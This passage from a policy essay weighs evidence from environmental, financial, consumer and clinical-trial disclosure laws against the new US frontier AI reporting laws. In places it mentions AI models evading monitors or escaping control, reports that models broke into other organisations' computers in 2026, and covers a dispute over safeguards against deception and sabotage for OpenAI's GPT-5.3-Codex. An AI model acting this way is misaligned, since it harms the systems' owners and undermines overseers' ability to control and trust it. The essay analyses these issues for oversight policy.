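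*Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) found that newspapers played a similar role with the Toxics Release Inventory. Among 25,523 plants, those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions.

The fracking study still can't trace salt in a river to a particular operator. States also chose when to adopt their rules, although the study found no sign that worsening water quality or growing protest prompted them. The size of the effect is also a little surprising, because *Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that each new well raised salt levels only very slightly. A drop in salt of a tenth or more across a whole watershed makes sense only if many wells contributed to it.

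### Greenhouse gases

The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires large facilities, usually those that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent a year, to report their emissions. It was meant to inform future climate policy and doesn't require them to cut emissions. Facilities began measuring in 2010 and sent their first reports to the EPA in 2011, and the agency published them in January 2012. Because of this delay, researchers can separate the effect of reporting to a regulator from the effect of publication.

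Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American facilities with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. After the American facilities' emissions were published around 2012, they fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian trend. Lower output and moving production abroad did not explain the drop, and companies increased their capital spending, as one would expect if they were buying cleaner equipment. The weakness of comparing two countries is that any other change that affected American but not Canadian industry around 2012 could look like an effect of disclosure.

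Tomar's explanation is that facilities used the data to compare themselves with their competitors. A cement works can't easily tell whether its emissions per dollar of sales are high until it sees other works' figures. If this explanation is right, the facilities that looked worst in the published data should have cut their emissions most, and they did. The pattern disappeared when Tomar ranked facilities by more recent figures that competitors could not yet have seen. Differences between facilities in the same industry also shrank by 20% to 31%.

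Emissions fell more in states whose senators favoured climate action, so facilities seem to have cared about their rank because they feared climate legislation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

Tomar also estimated emissions for 2008 and 2009, before facilities had to measure them. Emissions did not fall significantly when facilities began measuring and reporting to the EPA in private, but they did fall after the EPA published the data. This result depends on modelled figures for the early years, but it agrees with the drinking water studies, in which violations that regulators had known about for years became less common once suppliers also had to tell customers.

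Power plants are a separate case because their emissions were already public, though in a form that was hard to use, and the programme only made the figures more prominent. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared plants in the programme with mostly smaller plants outside it from 2004 to 2018. Emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7% at the reporting plants. The fall was larger at plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 share index, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of shareholder pressure. That doesn't fit well with Tomar's findings, though Tomar looked at other industries.

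Part of the 7% may be due to cheap natural gas. Reporting plants were more likely than others to change their main fuel, and gas became much cheaper relative to coal in this period. Yang and colleagues reply that the 25,000-tonne threshold is arbitrary, so a coal plant just above it should have had no more reason to switch than one just below. This argument is strong only for plants close to the threshold, but their main comparison includes plants of every size.

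Most troubling, when a company owned plants on both sides of the reporting threshold, emission rates at its non-reporting plants rose by 25% to 56% relative to plants whose owners had nothing to report. Yang and colleagues found no reduction when they averaged over all of a company's plants. Some owners seem to have moved their emissions to plants that didn't have to report them.

How much this shift matters depends on how much of a company's electricity comes from non-reporting plants. Suppose a company generates 95% of its electricity at reporting plants and all its plants start with the same emission rate. If the rate falls by 7% at the reporting plants and rises by 25% to 56% at the others, the company's average rate still falls by roughly 4% to 5%. The shift cancels the reduction only if the non-reporting plants produce a much larger share. The company-level estimate is also imprecise,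 because 93% of the observations come from companies with at least one reporting plant, which leaves very few for comparison. The shift is probably real, but the study doesn't show that it cancelled the reduction. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, who also studied whole companies, found that those in the programme reduced their emissions relative to their size more than other companies did, but not their total emissions.

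The programme may not survive much longer. It covers more than 8,000 sources in 47 industries (CSIS, *Beyond Climate Policy*), and in 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for most of these sources. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, called the programme "burdensome" and said that ending it would save businesses up to $2.4 billion over ten years, according to the consultancy G&A Institute. The agency then moved the deadline for 2025 data from March 31 to October 30, 2026 while it considered the proposal (JD Supra, *Why Capital Markets Still Demand Methane Data Despite EPA Rollbacks*). In August 2026 the oil and gas industry was trying to weaken the methane rules but keep the wider system, which it relies on (Santarsiero, 2026, *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*). A disclosure law that only produces information for later policy is vulnerable if a later government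 doesn't want that policy.

### Do training runs meet the same conditions?

All these cases had something to count and many similar plants, wells or water systems to compare. Somebody whose opinion mattered to the operator could see the information, and the operator could afford to improve. Each of these conditions seems to have helped, and frontier AI meets them only in part, though nobody has shown that disclosure fails without them.

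The hardest part is measuring the risk. A developer can measure the FLOP in a training run quite accurately, but that is like measuring a power plant's electricity output rather than its emissions. There is no standard measure of how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers can report test scores, but these vary with the choice of test and with how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. Bonetti and colleagues could also check the drillers' conduct against independently collected river samples, whereas outsiders have no comparable evidence about a training run.

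Catastrophes are also too rare to show a trend. Health violations occurred in about 7% of the yearly records for water systems, often enough for researchers to detect a one-third drop across tens of thousands of systems. For AI, researchers would have to count smaller failures, such as stolen model weights or a model evading its monitors, but the state laws define incidents too narrowly to include many of these.

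Comparison between companies is easier to arrange. The facilities Tomar studied could learn from thousands of others because they all reported the same gases in the same units. There are few frontier developers, and each largely chooses its own tests. Legislators could make the developers easier to compare by requiring some tests in a common format. A developer that saw it was the only one without a particular safeguard might then add it. But with so few companies, researchers will have very few developers outside the laws to compare with those the laws cover. Even if the laws work, researchers may be unable to prove it with the methods used for water and power plants.

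It also matters who receives the disclosure. In both the drinking water and greenhouse gas cases, telling a regulator privately seems to have achieved less than telling the public. This raises doubts about the confidential summaries that AI developers send to states about the risks of using their models internally. The comparison isn't exact, since the EPA had no plan to act on an individual plant's greenhouse gas report, whereas a state official who reads about a dangerous model might at least raise the alarm. But if officials don't act, there is little reason to expect confidential summaries to change much.

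Public reports on AI would also lack the local pressure that worked on fracking. People near a well have a particular interest in it, and their local newspaper covers it. The neighbours of a data centre may object to its noise or water use, but the model it trains puts them in no more danger than anyone else. Greenhouse gases are the closer parallel because their harm is also spread across the world. Facilities still cut those emissions, apparently because they expected legislation, so reports on AI may do the most good while developers believe a stricter law is likely.

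Finally, the polluters mostly knew how to pollute less. A driller could handle wastewater more carefully, and a coal plant could burn gas instead. Better wastewater treatment cost about $1.6 million for a well costing $4 million to $12 million, according to estimates that Bonetti and colleagues cite, but it didn't require anyone to stop drilling. Some AI safety improvements are similar, such as tighter security for model weights or a few more weeks of outside testing. Others would mean delaying a product while competitors release theirs. And developers don't yet have a dependable way to prevent a model from escaping their control, however much pressure a bad report puts on them.

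## Did disclosure to investors change how companies behave?

American companies have had to publish financial information for investors since the 1930s. Most of these rules exist to help investors judge what a share is worth, but Congress wrote a few in the hope that investors' reactions would change conduct that harms other people. There is fairly good evidence that disclosure helps investors. The best evidence on whether it protects anyone else comes from two parts of a 2010 law, and the two had very different results.

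### Helping investors price shares

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress made companies describe their business and finances when they issued new shares, and made those listed on stock exchanges publish regular accounts. It also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce these duties. To see whether buyers were any better off, *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (Stigler, 1964) compared industrial shares issued in 1923–28, before the SEC existed, with those issued in 1949–55. Stigler measured each share's price against the market. If a share rose 50% while the market doubled, its score was 150/200, or 75%, so its buyer had lost a quarter relative to the market.

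After one year the average score was 81.9% for the earlier shares and 81.6% for the later ones, so buyers in both periods had lost nearly a fifth relative to the market. The later shares did better after three and four years, but Stigler put this down largely to the many companies that issued shares in 1928, just before the Great Depression. He doubted that the SEC had "saved the purchasers of new securities one dollar" after accounting for the cost of regulation.

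The comparison is weak because a depression and a world war separated the two periods. The averages also don't show that scores after one year varied about half as much in the later period. That may be a benefit, since most investors would prefer the same average return with less chance of a disastrous loss. Stigler attributed the smaller variation to fewer young companies issuing shares, which would be a drawback of regulation if the SEC had deterred them.

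Congress provided a better test in 1964, when it extended the disclosure duties to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. Companies on the exchanges already had these duties, so researchers could use them for comparison. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) used an event study, the method Hamilton applied to the Toxics Release Inventory. Shares in the most affected companies gained about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From when the law was first proposed to when it took effect, they gained 11.5% to 22.1% more than shares in similar companies on the exchanges.

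The larger estimate is less certain, because more than a year of other news could have affected it. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of company insiders, who could no longer profit as easily from what they alone knew. But investors clearly valued the information. The legal scholar Jackson, looking back sixty years later, concludes that Stigler was right to demand evidence and probably wrong about this extension. He cites Allen Ferrell's finding that over-the-counter shares became much less volatile after the extension. Seligman adds that critics such as Stigler underestimated the historical evidence of fraud.

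Greenstone and colleagues suggest that disclosure made managers focus more narrowly on the value of the company's shares. If so, it changed how companies behaved, but for the benefit of shareholders.

### Mine safety

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mostly a law about banks, also requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include injuries and safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. They must file a separate notice, Form 8-K, each time they receive an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious breach. All of this information was already on the federal mine safety agency's website, but the law also put it in documents that investors were used to reading.

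*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. The disclosure requirement reduced citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the university of three of the researchers. Companies report their own injuries and could have hidden some, but inspectors issue the citations, which also fell. Output per worker fell by 0.9%, which is consistent with mines taking real precautions that slowed the work.

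Investors reacted to the filings. When a danger order appeared in an 8-K as well as on the agency's website, the typical share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when it appeared only on the website. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much in those cases, and funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly.

Listed companies may have become more careful because of a mining disaster rather than the disclosure rule. Three months before the act passed, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, was a listed company, and other listed companies may have feared similar attention. This objection applies less to the share price evidence, which compares danger orders by where they appeared.

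### Conflict minerals

Another section of the Dodd-Frank Act was meant to weaken armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, many of which raised money by taxing or controlling mines. Companies that report to the SEC must ask where the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from. If a company has reason to believe that some came from Congo or a neighbouring country, it must trace the minerals further (known as due diligence) and report what it finds, but it may still buy them.

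The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed the rule since the first filings in 2014. Most companies that tried to trace their minerals failed, even after nine years of practice. For 2015 filings, GAO (2016) estimated that 67% of the companies that did due diligence could not confirm the source, and about 97% could not tell whether the minerals had benefited armed groups. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* review of the 2022 filings put the share that could not determine the origin at 53%, and its final review, *Conflict Minerals* (2024), put it at 62% for 2023. These figures come from samples, so some of the change between years may be due to chance. By 2023, 15% of companies that did due diligence said they could tell whether armed groups had benefited, and all of those companies reported that none had.

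Information about where a metal came from was hard to get, whereas a mine owner knows how many of its own workers were hurt. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers, many of them several steps removed from the company that processed the metal. In 2023 an estimated 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers to their supplier surveys. Smelting also removes the chemical traces that would identify an ore's origin, and smelters often treat their source countries as a trade secret.

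The rule's effect near the mines is more disputed. Using data from 2004 to 2022, GAO compared parts of eastern Congo that the rule was likely to affect more with parts it was likely to affect less. It found no fall in violence and linked the rule to a spread of violence around small gold mines. Armed groups had a reason to move to these mines because gold is easy to carry and hard to trace, and much of Congo's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule doesn't cover. The SEC disputed some of the findings and parts of the method. GAO made adjustments, but they did not materially change its results.

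Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) reported more favourable results in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and counted the conflicts in each from 2010 to 2019. After companies began filing, conflicts in the mining areas of Congo and its neighbours fell by about 35% relative to other areas. They also found that more companies bought from a smelter, directly or through suppliers, after it was certified as conflict-free. Companies whose filings were downloaded more often moved further towards certified smelters, which suggests they were worried about their reputations.

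The two results conflict less than they appear to. The comparison by Baik and colleagues starts in 2010, the year the act passed, while GAO's data start six years before that and include calmer years. Earlier studies found that the act's passage made violence in eastern Congo worse, possibly because miners lost their jobs and armed groups turned to looting, so part of the 35% fall could be a recovery from damage the law had done. When Baik and colleagues looked only at eastern Congo, they found less conflict near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and weak evidence of more near gold mines, which is similar to GAO's account of violence moving. The rule probably made some mines safer, but there is only weak evidence that it made the region safer.

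The disclosure rule changed what companies bought. In *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports*, Nagamori and Nishimura (2025) used trade records to show that after the SEC adopted the rule, Congo's tin went almost entirely to Malaysia, where smelters could process it through a certified route. Much of it had previously gone to China. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcing the due diligence part of the rule, but the trade pattern lasted until 2019, when American restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei set off a rush for tin. Nagamori and Nishimura also argue that demand for Congolese tin stopped responding to price, but this finding is less certain because they had only 47 monthly observations, from two importing countries, for the years of full enforcement.

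Other buyers seem to have avoided the region altogether. In June the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They argued that it had driven American companies out of central Africa, to China's benefit. They also said companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on it, an estimate that comes from a 2015 newspaper report. Companies still had to file by June 1 this year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). The SEC has also proposed rescinding newer disclosure rules, on climate, that it adopted in 2024 (Biddle-Castillo, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*). Investor advocates may challenge that decision in court, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

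### What financial reports have that AI filings lack

Companies' financial accounts are useful to investors partly because accounting standards define terms such as revenue and profit. A company can't pick the most flattering definition, and analysts can compare its figures with a competitor's. An outside auditor checks the accounts against bank statements, invoices and stock. Investors who lose money because of a false statement can sue, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Many readers also have a strong financial reason to look for problems, especially short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. These checks make lying riskier, but fraud still happens, as it did at the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts.

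The mine safety figures had most of these advantages. The conflict minerals reports had few, although companies could be liable for failing to comply in good faith. After a free speech ruling, the SEC's staff asked for an independent audit only from companies that called their products conflict-free, so only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 included one.

AI filings are closer to the conflict minerals reports. Developers largely choose their own tests, so readers may find almost nothing to compare between two transparency reports. Only Illinois will require outside audits. Without agreed standards, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own procedures but will find it harder to judge whether those procedures were adequate.

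Liability is also lighter than under securities law. For any company that California's AI law counts as large, the maximum penalty for a false statement is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue. Investors can't sue under that law, though a developer with listed shares is still liable for what it tells them in its securities filings. Nobody with money at stake sees the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

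AI developers do have one advantage over electronics manufacturers, because a developer can find out what its model did in a test without surveying 1,000 suppliers. The mine study also suggests an easy experiment. Legislators could require developers with listed shares to repeat their main safety results and any critical incidents in their reports to investors. Like the mine safety rule, this requirement would produce no new information.

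### Where shareholders and the public part

Such an experiment would help only if investors wanted the developer to be more careful. Mining investors often wanted safer mines, because a dangerous mine can cost its owner money through fines, closures and lawsuits. Some AI failures would also cost the developer money. If thieves steal a model's weights, for example, the developer loses a valuable asset, so its shareholders have good reason to want better security.

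Catastrophic risk is different because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion that could add $10 billion to its value by releasing a model early. The release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage and wipes out the company. On average, its shareholders gain:

0.99 × $110 billion − $100 billion = $8.9 billion

The average loss to the world is about $50 billion. The developer could disclose all of these numbers, and a shareholder who cared only about this investment would still vote for the release. If disclosure also makes managers focus on the share price, as Greenstone and colleagues suggest it did in the 1960s, it could add to the pressure to release.

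Not all shareholders have such narrow interests. A pension fund that owns a small part of every large company would lose far more in a $5 trillion disaster than it could gain from one developer's early release, and its members would have to live through the disaster too. But such a fund has little time for any one of its thousands of holdings, and it needs some way to press for caution. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, shareholders can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting, such as a request for an independent safety review. In September the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind that rule. Shareholders could still sell their shares, but this would put little pressure on a developer with plenty of other willing investors.

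## Did disclosure protect consumers and patients?

Shareholders may want a company to take risks that everyone else would refuse. Consumers and patients do not have this conflict, because lawmakers require firms to inform them for their own protection. But most of the forms they receive seem to have done little for them. Restaurant hygiene grades are the most praised exception, though the evidence for them is weaker than their supporters thought. Clinical trial registers have a better record, at least where researchers had something to lose by ignoring them.

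### The case against mandated disclosure

The best-known critics of mandatory disclosure are the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require one party to inform another, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding. They then surveyed the research on whether such laws work and concluded that the laws generally don't.

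People rarely read what firms disclose. One software company used its licence agreement to offer $1,000 to any user who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. In a more systematic study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, about one person in a thousand scrolled through a website's terms before agreeing to them. The median reader spent 29 seconds on the page, though the terms averaged more than 2,000 words.

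People who do read disclosures often misunderstand them. American lenders must state a loan's annual percentage rate, which Congress hoped would let borrowers compare offers. Most borrowers apparently think the rate applies to the original loan rather than to the balance, which shrinks as they repay, so they expect to pay about twice the true finance charge. Even just after hearing a treatment explained far more thoroughly than a busy doctor could manage, patients commonly answer only a third to a half of simple questions about it correctly.

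Even a clear explanation may not change a decision. Patients rarely change their minds after a doctor explains a treatment's risks. Several states passed laws on what doctors must tell women about mastectomy, and under some of them, doctors risked discipline. Use of breast-conserving surgery then rose by 6% to 13%, but the increase faded within a year.

Lawmakers keep adding forms anyway because forms look cheap. A form costs the government almost nothing, the firm seems to bear the expense, and nobody loses a choice. The Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to none. A scandal produces demands for a new disclosure, but almost nobody campaigns to repeal an old one, and when a form fails, legislators tend to conclude that it needed different contents. An American home buyer may now receive 49 separate disclosure documents with a mortgage, according to a count that Bubb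 (2015), in *TMI?*, takes from the two professors' later book. Each new form also competes with the others for readers' attention.

In the earlier paper, the professors accepted that very simple information sometimes helps. Their position later hardened, and in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

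This case against disclosure is convincing for long forms that firms give to inexperienced people facing an unfamiliar decision. It is less convincing against disclosure in general, because most of the evidence measures whether readers make better decisions, and a disclosure law can also succeed by making firms behave better. For example, water suppliers reduced their violations once they had to report them to customers, even though those customers could not switch suppliers.

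Few people expect the public to read a frontier developer's transparency report, so the findings about borrowers and patients don't count for much against AI laws. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's warning that cheap disclosure mandates can displace better regulation is a stronger objection. A legislature under pressure after an AI incident can add a reporting duty at little cost to the state and then feel that it has dealt with the problem.

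### Simple grades and expert readers

Defenders of disclosure mainly reply that a law can reduce the information to a grade or score that anyone can understand, or can rely on experts to read the details and explain them to everyone else.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept part of this. They argue that people facing a hard choice usually want advice more than data, and often get it from *Consumer Reports* or Michelin stars, which no law requires. But they doubt that lawmakers can keep a compulsory score simple, because each new complaint gives them a reason to add to it. A single number also leaves out things that matter to some people. For example, a loan's percentage rate doesn't show whether the borrower will pay a penalty for repaying early.

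Bubb accepts much of their critique but rejects a presumption against all disclosure. Some disclosures work by drawing attention to a subject, even if people learn few facts from them. When Starbucks had to post calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6%. Customers were no better at estimating the counts than before, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when they explained their choices. Bubb wants researchers to test each kind of disclosure separately.

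One such test supports the reply about expert readers. San Francisco worked with Yelp to show restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site, where people were already choosing places to eat. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, a summary of the experiment, this reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. The city already had the scores, so the improvement came from how and where Yelp displayed them.

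Intermediaries can also check the disclosure scheme itself. In *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of restaurant grading, Ho argues that governments should release detailed inspection records so that outsiders can judge how well food safety programmes work. Ho later led a re-examination of the most famous restaurant grading scheme.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display a card with their inspection grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had visited these kitchens for years, but restaurants had not posted the results at the door.

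In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles using inspection records, sales tax data and hospital admissions. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had not responded to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Inspectors might have become more generous once a low score could hurt a business, so Jin and Leslie also looked at illness. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California.

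The 20% figure became influential. Fung, Graham and Weil made the grades their model of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates they examined.

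Ho's team had also believed the finding. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much from year to year that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the original five years of hospital data to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous than admissions.

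One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state in the years before Los Angeles County began grading restaurants. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases were already falling by 1996, as egg producers tightened their safety practices, and they kept falling after the county introduced grades. Between 1997 and 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

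Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with all of California, including the north, which largely escaped the outbreak. Ho's team therefore ran the original statistical model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The model showed a "benefit" of about the same size, although none of the counties had changed its policy.

The model used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, to separate food poisoning from general trends in health. But it also wrongly assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, where food poisoning was falling while the other illnesses were rising. Once Ho's team corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero.

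Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for instance because restaurant chains cleaned up all their branches at once. The outbreak is the better explanation, because it is hard to see why the rule would have had twice as large an effect in Orange County as in Los Angeles, and Ho's team tested for spillovers and found no significant ones.

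The grades may still have prevented some illness. Given the standard error of the corrected estimate, the plausible effects range from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the data can't exclude a benefit nearly as large as the original estimate. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, too few for a precise answer. Ho's team didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The cards probably influenced where people ate, but there is no good evidence that fewer of them fell ill.

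Nobody re-examined the illness finding for nearly 15 years, partly because hospital data are hard to obtain. Checking whether California's confidential AI filings achieve anything would be even harder, because researchers cannot see them.

### Food labels that nobody checked

People often compare AI documentation to nutrition labels, which shoppers do use. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the labels relatively successful. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labels became compulsory, for example, though tastes were changing anyway, and people who cut down on one fatty food often ate more of another.

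A label is only useful if it is accurate, but the government has made little effort to check. Regulators gave up random checks even though nearly half of the products they sampled in 1994 had labels that misstated their vitamin content. Shen and colleagues add that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture divide responsibility for labels under several statutes and define some claims differently, while the Federal Trade Commission polices advertising.

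Private lawsuits fill only part of the gap. Federal law gives shoppers no right to sue over a false label, though some have sued under state law. Competitors can sue, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over Coca-Cola's pomegranate claims. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own claims that its juice prevented disease.

A food label is easier to check than an AI developer's report because anyone can buy a jar and send it to a laboratory. Rivals and researchers can test a released model through its public interface, but they can't repeat tests on an unreleased version or confirm how the developer trained it. If agencies with many scientists stopped checking vitamins, a small state office is unlikely to check much of what AI developers tell it unless a law gives it the money and access to do so.

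### Registering trials in advance

The closest parallel to disclosing training runs is the registration of clinical trials. In a clinical trial, researchers test a treatment on people, usually by giving it to some of them, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. Sponsors must now enter most trials of drugs and medical devices in a public register near the start and add the results after the trial ends.

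Trial registers became important because drug companies and academics often published only the trials that went well. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing trials in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help children. That September the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling their first patient. In 2007 Congress expanded the legal duty to register trials and added a duty to report results, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main question.

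A register entry must name the trial's primary outcome, the measurement by which the researchers will judge the treatment. Without this commitment, they can measure many things and then present whichever turned out well as the purpose of the trial. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If researchers look at 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one seems to show a benefit is:

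1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked for signs that registration had stopped this. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards, when researchers were registering their trials.

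Registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over these decades, which left less for a new drug to add, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. The study covers only 55 trials, and all the registered ones are recent, so it can't separate the effect of registration from other changes over time. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main result, so registration probably accounts for a good part of the drop.

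### Reporting the results

The duty to report results has worked less well. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American law. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% overall, and the on-time share had not risen since mid-2018. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, as were organisations that ran many trials compared with those that ran few.

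The law allowed the FDA to fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, but for years the agency relied on private warning letters. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, over a kidney cancer trial. By then it had been able to impose fines for more than 13 years but had not fined anyone. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reviewed 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that about half had reported results late or not at all. The inspector general also found that the institutes had continued to fund researchers who had not reported earlier results.

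The journals had much more success with registration. Researchers who failed to register could not publish in a leading journal, which matters a great deal to a scientific career, and editors could impose that penalty without a court or inspector. A researcher who had already published, or had lost interest in a failed drug, had little to lose by leaving the results section blank.

Frontier AI developers resemble the large drug companies more than the universities. There are only a few of them, they have lawyers, and anyone can notice a missing transparency report, so most will probably file on time. The content of the reports is a bigger concern than whether developers file them.

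### Where the parallel with training runs breaks

A clinical trial has a fixed question, such as whether a drug reduces heart attacks over five years, and a way to measure the answer. Most training runs have no such question or measure. Developers want a model that is better at a wide range of tasks. They may change the data or methods partway through, and the finished model may have abilities that nobody planned to test. A register of training runs would make runs harder to conceal, but it would not by itself establish what counted as a bad result.

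A developer could register its safety tests instead. Before training began, it would state which dangerous abilities it planned to test for, how hard the testers would try to bring them out, and what score would lead it to delay release or add a safeguard. It could still run other tests later, just as trial researchers may report unregistered outcomes, but readers would know which tests it had chosen in advance. They would also see if it dropped a test or raised a threshold after a worrying result. The state laws partly do this, to a small extent, by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and justify material changes. But a framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, and the developer may keep its thresholds vague.

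Registering AI safety tests would solve a slightly different problem from registering drug trials. Drug researchers usually hope to find an effect, and a register stops them from searching until they find one by chance. AI developers usually hope to find no danger, and a company can get that result while reporting honestly if it registers a weak test, such as one that gives the model no tools and only one attempt at each task. A useful AI register would therefore need to record how much effort the testers made and how small a danger the test could detect. It would also need updating, because a test that seems difficult when a training run starts may be too easy by the time it ends.

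Drug companies also can't sell a new drug until the FDA has examined the evidence and approved it, so the public register adds to the FDA's existing power to reject a drug. The American AI laws have no equivalent check.

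## What did the AI reporting laws reveal in their first year?

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. In the following months, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. The public learned of this from victims, outside researchers, journalists, a foreign prime minister and the companies themselves. No incident report to California is publicly known, though OpenAI reported two incidents to the EU. The documents developers must publish proved more useful, because a watchdog group soon used them to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules.

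### GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and an allegation against OpenAI was an early test of that duty. OpenAI's framework ranks models by the serious harm they could help to cause. In early February the company released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. At that level the framework requires extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

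OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

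This reading makes some sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to go rogue. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that the company should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found them unambiguous.

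The dispute seems to have had no public outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a finding or a fine since.

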